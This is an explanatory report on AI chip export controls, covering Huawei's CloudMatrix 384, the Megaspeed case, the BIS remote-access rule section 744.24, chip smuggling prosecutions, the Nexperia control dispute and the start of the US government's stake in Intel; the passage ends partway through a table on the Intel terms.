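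Liao lists yield, HBM integration, interposer capacity and the supply of advanced substrates among China's remaining weaknesses. Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace foreign suppliers. They include Hwatsing, which makes grinding and polishing machines, and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary, which makes plating and cleaning machines. BIS put the ACM subsidiary on the Entity List in December 2024.

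A Chinese securities report quoted by Wilcox argues that packaging, rather than chipmaking, now limits the supply of AI computing power. Huawei seems to need too little packaging for capacity alone to be the limit. If each of its 1.6 million planned Ascend dies sits with four memory stacks on a wiring layer of 1,300 square millimetres, about 36 of these layers fit on a wafer. Huawei would then need some 3,700 wafers a month, about 5 per cent of TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. Other Chinese designers need packaging too, but the bigger problem is probably yield. Allen's estimate of Huawei's packaging losses, the only public one, dates from early 2025.

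### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows how much a company can achieve by joining older dies. It links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, each with two dies, into one system. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell accelerators, also with two dies each.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 768 | 144 |
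| Dense 16-bit operations per second (thousand trillion) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Kilowatts per thousand trillion operations | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast, but it uses 3.9 times as much power and more than four times as much processor silicon. Packaging can reduce the energy needed to move data between dies, but it cannot remove this penalty, because the energy for each calculation depends mostly on the transistors.

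Most of the connections are also outside the package, in optical links between chips. The two dies inside a 910C exchange data at 540 gigabytes per second, according to Huawei, compared with 10,000 for the two dies in Nvidia's Blackwell. Software can treat a Blackwell as one large chip much more easily than it can a 910C.

The extra electricity is affordable. Huawei's system uses roughly 317 kilowatts more than an equally fast set of Nvidia machines, which would use about 242. Running constantly for a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $220,000, less than 3 per cent of the system's reported price of around $8 million. The extra dies are harder to obtain. For the same computing speed, Huawei needs about 2.7 times as much silicon as Nvidia, and SMIC produces far fewer good dies than TSMC. Joining dies lets China build very fast individual systems, but does much less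 to increase the total computing power it can produce. Nvidia can also use every improvement in packaging, and it starts with better dies.

### China's draft rule on wafer bonding

China has meanwhile developed bonding technology that foreign companies want. On 16 October 2026 its government published a draft revision of its list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI-related additions and mentions the design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26, and describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

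The memory provisions of China's draft export rule could affect Samsung and SK Hynix. YMTC, the Chinese flash-memory maker, produces memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds the wafers together. Both Korean companies have reportedly sought licences to its patents for their own bonded memory. Downing (2026) reports in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that exporting this technology would require Beijing's approval under the draft. The draft also covers DRAM technology, but not finished chips or storage drives.

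HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) lists three criteria for China's draft controls on exporting memory-chip designs: wafer bonding, a data rate of at least 1.5 gigabits per second, or a density of at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. If any one is enough, the rule would cover nearly all current memory designs, since even ordinary DDR4 runs at up to 3.2 gigabits per second. Provincial authorities would have 30 working days to review an application, and another 15 to issue the licence after the companies sign a contract. The article, from a Hungarian hardware site, gives the wrong year for the draft.

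Chinese law treats licensing a patent to a foreign company as an export of technology, while the EAR do not cover published patents. Beijing could therefore block a Chinese company's patent deal, but Washington could not use the EAR to block a similar deal by an American company. If Beijing stopped YMTC from licensing its patents to Samsung, Samsung could still bond wafers, because the patents are public and it has its own engineers, but it would risk being sued wherever YMTC holds patents. If Samsung has already signed a permanent licence, it would probably be as hard to recall as AMD's licence to Tongfu.

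## Megaspeed and rented computing power outside China

A Chinese company that cannot get enough accelerators at home can have them smuggled in or rent them in another country. Smuggling breaks American law, but renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026 and has remained legal up to a limit since then. The two are easy to confuse because both can begin when a company in Singapore or Malaysia orders Nvidia servers and says it will run them in its own data centre. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, may have been involved in both.

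### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, and Bloomberg describes it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that it took its current name in March 2023 and that Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, became its sole owner that November. By Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that is about 115,000 to 153,000 chips, more than Nvidia appears to have delivered to China under licence a year later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals, which may include orders that Nvidia never filled.

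The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of diversion. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating whether Megaspeed and several other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents also carried out an inspection in Singapore that June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

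Megaspeed may have rented computing power to Alibaba. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company in Singapore, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments linked to the rental of AI computing power. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them over the internet, American law at the time probably allowed it, but if the servers went on to China, the payments helped finance smuggling.

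| Question | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed buy Nvidia servers on a large scale? | established |
| Did any of its chips reach China? | alleged; under criminal investigation in the US, with no known charges against the company |
| Did anyone make false declarations to buy the servers? | under investigation in Singapore since February 2025 |
| Did Alibaba pay in advance to rent computing power? | reported, but the details are unconfirmed |
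| Was Megaspeed really run from China? | not established; if its headquarters or parent was there, the sales needed licences |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips. In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, although they warned her for playing down her role in the company. Senior House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department to say by 1 December whether anyone halted the American inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia.

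On 23 November BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. All seven now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in its rule that any diversion had occurred. The listing stops new deliveries and makes spare parts harder to get, but the servers Megaspeed already has can keep running. Singapore's prime minister said on 24 November that his country's investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

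Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but the board brought him back hours before the US blacklisted Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

### Why renting was legal

BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 left renting out computing power outside the EAR because the provider keeps its chips and sends the customer only the results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS took the same view of software running on an American server. Foreign users could use the software remotely if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

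Since 2023 a company with a Chinese parent had needed a licence to buy the chips itself, even for a data centre in Malaysia, so someone else had to own them. In May 2025 BIS also warned that sellers might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule also contains claims about whether past rentals were legal, which the law firm Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute.

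Newspapers reported several large rentals in 2025. The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers and took the results home. The last column of the table compares each rental with the limit BIS has since set.

| Rental | Reported size | Multiple of the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company, Malaysia | 300 servers, or about 2,400 chips | about 3, if the chips were H100s |
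| INF Tech, Jakarta | about 2,300 Blackwell chips | about 7 |
| Tencent, Osaka | most of a site with about 15,000 Blackwell chips | up to 45 |

Renting out chips abroad leaves the US government with more control than selling them to China, because the operator can cut off the customer and the chips stay in a country where American officials may be able to inspect them. But the customer keeps any model it trains. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. A customer that has copied such a file before being cut off can still use the model, though it can't train another on the rented chips.

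### What section 744.24 requires

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The section applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and also covers customers from Macau and the other D:5 countries.

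Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. An operator therefore can't protect itself by not asking who its customers are. The rule also directs operators and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. But a seller that investigates properly and is still deceived has not knowingly done anything wrong.

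Under the rule, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. A Chinese-founded company no longer counts as Chinese if it really moves abroad and has no parent left in China. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the rule gives other companies a reason to do the same.

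BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Otherwise, an operator could easily avoid the limits on individual data centres by dividing one large installation between neighbouring buildings.

The section also applies when the use of a chip changes after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers and wants to rent them all to Tencent in 2027. The operator would need a licence even if the chips never left the building, and so would a later owner that had no part in the original purchase. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server would not remove the licence requirement, because the *de minimis* rule does not apply here.

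Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This threat may be weak for an operator that already has all the chips it wants, but most operators will need new chips within a few years.

BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company now has a better chance of renting chips abroad than of owning them there. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which determine what people see in online shops and on social media. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems, on chips that can also train language models. Data centre operators must check and report on these customers, but they often cannot see what a customer is running.

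The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations considered this unprecedented. BIS must now decide how to apply definitions that other officials wrote.

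### What a Chinese company can do below the limit

Before rounding, the H100's TPP is 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Under section 744.24, a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s, or about 95 servers, to Chinese customers without a licence. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a total processing performance of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips. Either amount is less than 1 per cent of the computing power in a data centre with 100,000 of the same chips.

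That is still enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, or 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. The same work would take 757 H100s about 153 days. DeepSeek's chip-hour total leaves out its earlier experiments, and V3 is two years old. A company trying to match the best models of late 2026 would need far more computing power, so the limit should hold it back much more than a company building a smaller model.

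A customer can also spread its demand across several providers. The rule counts the computing power at one data centre or a linked group, but apparently not the total that a single customer rents worldwide.

| What Chinese customers rent | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| 757 H100s at one data centre | no |
| 1,000 H100s at one data centre | yes |
| 757 H100s at each of four unconnected data centres | apparently not |
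| 757 H100s at each of four linked data centres | yes |
| 10,000 H100s inside the United States | apparently not, because nothing leaves the country |

Four separate sites would give a customer 3,028 H100s, more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. The sites would work well for tasks that need little communication, such as answering users' questions, producing training data or running small experiments. The slow links between them would make ordinary training harder. But researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that separate groups of chips could train a small model with about 500 times less communication than ordinary training. It is unclear whether the sites would count as linked data centres if a customer's own software connected them in this way, particularly without the operators' knowledge.

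It is also unclear whether several Chinese customers at one site share a single limit. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while the lawyers' summaries apply the limit to the data centre. If each customer had its own limit, one data centre could rent 757 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle both points in a final rule.

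*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. This condition does little to limit large providers. If every customer pays the same price, a provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still comply, but that would be more than six times BIS's limit.

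### Licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries

Unlike section 744.24, the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of what a seller knows about a data centre's customers. A Malaysian bank that wants a single server with eight H100s now needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. If BIS had been enforcing this requirement when Megaspeed was buying Nvidia's chips, officials could have examined the company's owners and plans before the chips arrived.

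Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, because of the exemption for American-owned buyers, which requires monthly reports from the exporter. This may be reasonable if American companies are easier to supervise, but it gives them a commercial advantage over local competitors. Section 744.24 still applies to American-owned data centres, so Amazon would need a licence to rent out more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

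Smugglers can respond by buying through countries not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and worse treatment under the export rules. President Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries." He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials, so it is uncertain how freely BIS will grant licences for the five countries.

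### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to control where computing power accumulated, regardless of who used it. Its AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), largely exempted 18 allies and gave most other countries a basic allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer as large as Megaspeed would have used up Malaysia's allocation by itself unless it qualified for separate approval. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

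Many allied and neutral governments disliked being put in different tiers, and chip companies objected to the paperwork. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, and the November rule has repealed most of it, including the control on model weights.

According to Morrison Foerster, the foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, and a licence exception remains for chips that companies send abroad for manufacturing rather than for use in a data centre. If the rule did not apply worldwide, the United States would have a weaker claim over a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Japan, and section 744.24 would be easier to avoid.

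### How many chips smugglers take to China

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because any estimate has to start from the deals that the press and prosecutors have discovered and guess at the rest, and nobody knows what share of the trade those deals represent.

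A month later the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that had reached China in three months. It reported a price of about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 B200s, or 65,000 at an annual rate. Measured by TPP, 65,000 B200s equal almost 150,000 H100s. The two estimates are similar in size, although they cover different years and the newspaper counted only the sales it could trace.

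By October 2026 the price of a smuggled Blackwell server had risen to about $2.8 million, nearly six times the earlier price. Newer chips and more expensive memory may explain some of the increase, but smugglers clearly aren't meeting the demand. If a server costs half a million dollars elsewhere, a smuggler can make over $2 million on each one, and a server is small enough to fit in a van.

### The main prosecutions

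By 16 November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Evertiq. The cases differ greatly in size. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In a Texas case made public the next month, a businessman pleaded guilty after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

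The largest case became public in March 2026, when New York prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese customers. At $40,000 per chip, that would be about 60,000 accelerators, far more than in the Florida and Texas cases combined. A few large buyers may account for much of the trade. If so, scrutinizing big orders would do more good than pursuing many small resellers.

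Singapore has brought its own cases since February 2025, when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each had the usual eight accelerators, the servers would contain about 7,300 in total.

American law allows up to 20 years in prison for a deliberate violation. But the organisers and customers are often in China, where American prosecutors cannot arrest them, and the chips are usually there too by the time a case reaches court.

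### Inspectors and location checks

In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, out of about a dozen posted abroad. Congress raised the bureau's budget for 2026 from $191 million to $235 million, which is still less than a tenth of what Megaspeed's affiliates spent on Nvidia hardware.

Inspections can also fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to convince auditors that the real ones were still there. An inspector who only counted servers could miss this, and so could one who checked serial numbers, if the labels had been copied.

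A chip that could report its own location would be harder to fake. In the most common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but not speed it up, so to fool the check they would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server, or keep the chip offline and explain why it had stopped answering.

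The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia opposes mandatory tracking, arguing that any hidden control in a chip would give hackers a target and make foreign customers distrust American products. But in December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had developed optional location software that relies partly on communication delays, starting with its Blackwell chips. The software is useful to honest operators who worry about theft, but smugglers will not install it if it is optional.

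A compulsory check would probably work well against the smuggling of chips that have a protected key and stay connected to the internet. It would not help enforce section 744.24, because a chip in Malaysia returns the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To identify who is renting the chip, BIS needs the operator's customer records, and often those of a reseller between the operator and the user.

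## Nexperia: state control of a chipmaker whose packaging is in China

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts, many of them for cars, rather than AI chips. It sells more than 110 billion parts a year at an average price of less than two cents. But like much of the AI chip industry, it makes wafers in one country and packages them in another. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government and a Dutch court took control of the company, and China blocked exports from the plant that packaged most of its products. The case is a test of what a government gains by controlling a chipmaker when a later production step happens abroad.

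Nexperia grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips and is based in Nijmegen. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and has packaging plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. The head of its Chinese business says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, before the dispute.

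### The US affiliates rule

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. That did not restrict sales to Nexperia, because a listing then covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries.

BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their combined stakes and any ownership through intermediate companies.

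| Owners of the buyer | Does the affiliates rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|
| One listed company with 100 per cent, as with Nexperia | yes |
| Two listed companies with 30 and 20 per cent | yes |
| A holding company with 50 per cent, itself half owned by a listed company | yes |
| One listed company with 49 per cent | no, but the seller must investigate further |

In the third row, the listed company's effective stake is only a quarter. A seller can break the rule without knowing who owns its customer. If it cannot work out the ownership percentages, it must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. BIS can exempt a subsidiary that poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed parent, and the Dutch government was seeking an exemption for Nexperia.

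The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade deal between the United States and China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. While the rule is suspended, BIS is applying the old standard, which it called insufficient to protect national security in 2025.

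### The Dutch order and the court

On 30 September 2025, a day after the American rule took effect, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law the government had last used in 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business. The order also barred Nexperia and 30 related entities from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, though normal production could continue.

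According to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, the ministry had been negotiating with Nexperia since 2023 and believed the company was breaking agreements meant to protect its know-how. The government accused the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and product assets to a foreign company.

Other Nexperia executives took their own complaints to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, on 1 October. The court suspended Zhang the same day. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension on 7 October and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. One of the court's concerns was a conflict of interest, because Zhang had told Nexperia to place €200 million of orders with a Chinese company in which he had an interest, according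 to *Nexperia*, an explanation of the case by the law firm AMS Advocaten.

### China's export ban and the carmakers

On 4 October the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports from Nexperia's plants and subcontractors in China. The Dutch authorities controlled the company's votes and its European factories, but this did not enable them to get finished parts through Chinese customs. The Dongguan plant had been packaging about 1.5 billion parts a week, or 70 per cent of shipments. Some were for Chinese customers, whom the ban did not affect.

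A car can contain hundreds of such parts, and a carmaker can't deliver it with one missing. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and cut output in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion), which is about half of Nexperia's yearly revenue. The German supplier Bosch put some workers on shorter hours.

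By its own figures, Nexperia has less than 10 per cent of the markets it serves, yet for a few months a shortage of its parts could stop a carmaker's assembly line. Rivals make equivalent parts, but they had little spare capacity for a sudden rush of orders, and a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it in brakes or steering.

The two halves of the company made the shortage worse. At the end of October the Dutch head office stopped supplying wafers directly to Dongguan, saying the plant refused to pay for them. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia also accuses the Chinese managers of opening unauthorised bank accounts and misusing company seals. In China a company's seal can bind it to a contract, so whoever holds the seal has much of the practical power to run the business. Nexperia estimated that Dongguan had enough wafers and finished goods for several months,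 and offered to sell wafers directly to customers, who would have to arrange the packaging themselves.

Talks between Washington and Beijing led to a deal in late October. The United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule, and China agreed to let exports from Nexperia's plants resume. The two governments informed the Netherlands of the deal, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). China then allowed exports through exemptions instead of lifting all its restrictions. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order and called the suspension "a constructive step".

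### One company, two supply chains

Nexperia remained divided after the order was suspended, because the court's measures were still in force. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found signs that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and had restricted the powers of European managers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* also describes how a rift between the Chinese plants and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production.

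Each half has since been replacing what it lost. The Dutch half has the European wafer factories and is expanding packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside companies. The Chinese half has the Dongguan plant and a smaller one in Wuxi, and it now buys wafers from Chinese manufacturers. These 12-inch wafers hold more than twice as many dies as the 8-inch wafers they replace, which has let the Chinese half lower some prices. Its head expects the three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

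Nexperia's Chinese half may be less advanced than reported. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, says the Chinese half reached mass production on 12-inch wafers in under 11 months. The company's head told Yicai Global only that it had gradually reached "risk production" in July and August, which usually means making early batches before a process has passed all its tests. Carmakers outside China would also have to approve the new parts.

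The split has been expensive for both sides. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its 2025 revenue fell by just 1 per cent, to $2.04 billion, but only the last quarter came after the split. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Losing Nexperia explains much of that drop, though Wingtech has also sold most of its electronics assembly business.

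### The position at the end of 2026

Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, are now suing each other in two countries. Wingtech is asking a court in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August, that court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain.

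On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million if it does not comply. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The Dutch court still has some leverage because it can act on Wingtech's shares in Nexperia, but it cannot force the Dongguan plant to accept wafers.

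Nexperia's court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says they proposed a "Two Circles" structure in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and hold only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or currently preparing to divide the company. They say returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia's business at serious risk because of export controls in several countries.

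The affiliates rule gives them a reason to reduce Wingtech's stake as well as its influence. Under the court's measures, a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares, and the American rule is based on ownership, regardless of who votes them. If BIS lets the rule take effect again in January, Nexperia will probably need licences for American goods unless BIS grants an exemption. Reducing Wingtech to a minority stake would remove the automatic restriction.

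### Was the Dutch order justified?

The Dutch government wanted to keep Nexperia's products available to Europe in an emergency, but most of them became unavailable within days of the order. Controlling the company did not give the Netherlands control of its supply chain, because Chinese managers controlled the Dongguan plant and Chinese customs blocked its exports. Dutch export controls on ASML's lithography machines avoid this problem, since the government can stop a machine before it leaves the country.

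The government can reply that it was protecting the wafer factories, patents and engineers in Europe. The court's findings support the government's worries about Zhang, and the European factories are still operating. If he had moved their technology to China, Europe could have lost the wafers as well as the packaging, and no trade deal would have brought the knowledge back.

But the order may have added little to what the court did. Nexperia's executives were already considering legal action when the minister intervened, and Leiden University's *Dutch Enterprise Chamber examines abuses at Nexperia* (2026) says he acted one day before the case was due in court. The court removed the chief executive and took away the owner's votes under ordinary company law. The court says the minister's order played no part in its February ruling. The minister couldn't be sure the judges would act, and a day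 might have been enough to transfer valuable files. Still, his order turned a company dispute into one between governments, and Beijing might have responded less harshly to the court alone.

American policy also affected the timing. Court papers published in October 2025 show that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the coming restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. Even without it, the government had good reason to fear that Nexperia would struggle if cut off from American tools and software.

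The weakest part of the Dutch plan was its sequence. Nexperia started its main expansion of packaging outside China only after the ban. If the government had first helped it build that capacity, or had asked carmakers to keep larger stocks, Beijing would have had less to withhold. Preparing openly for a break with Dongguan might have led Zhang to act sooner, but the talks had already lasted two years.

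### What carries over to AI chips

The United States has a similar gap in its chip production. TSMC makes processor dies for Nvidia in Arizona but still relies on Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so if Washington took over the Arizona factory, it would have dies but no working accelerators. Buying shares in a chipmaker, as the US government has done with Intel, doesn't fill such a gap unless the company can package its chips at home or in a dependable country.

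Beijing, however, cannot do to Nvidia what it did to Nexperia, because the leading plants for packaging AI chips are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. AMD is more exposed, since Tongfu packages many of its ordinary processors in Suzhou. For AI accelerators, the United States can pressure packaging companies abroad through the foundry rule, without owning any of them.

The affiliates rule could matter more for AI chips than it has for car parts. It would automatically cover unlisted factories that are at least half owned by SMIC or Huawei, which are one of the main gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. It would not cover companies that Huawei directs without owning. While the rule is suspended, BIS still has to find and list each subsidiary.

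Nexperia China's recovery is a poor guide to how quickly China could replace foreign AI technology. Diodes and simple transistors need neither EUV lithography nor high-bandwidth memory, and several Chinese companies already knew how to make the wafers.

Car parts are also much easier to stockpile than accelerators. At Nexperia's average price, 500 parts cost less than $10, so a carmaker could have kept several months' supply cheaply. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each and lose value as better ones appear.

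## Intel and the US government's share of chip sales

In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of Intel, the only American company that makes leading-edge processors in its own factories, and promised to vote its shares as the board recommends. The Dutch government, by contrast, had taken control of Nexperia's decisions without owning any shares. Also in August 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips in China in return for part of the revenue. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also includes BIS, which decides what Intel's competitors may export.

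### The terms of the Intel stake

Intel (2025) announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9 per cent. The $8.87 billion came from two awards Intel had already won in 2024: $5.7 billion of grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its grants by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

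Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out what the government gets:

| Part | Shares (million) | Price | When the government gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued shares | 274.6 | $20.74 | at closing, on 27 August 2025 |
| Shares in escrow | 158.7 | $20.00 | as it pays out the Secure Enclave money |
| Warrants | 240.5 | $20.00 | only if Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent by August 2030 |

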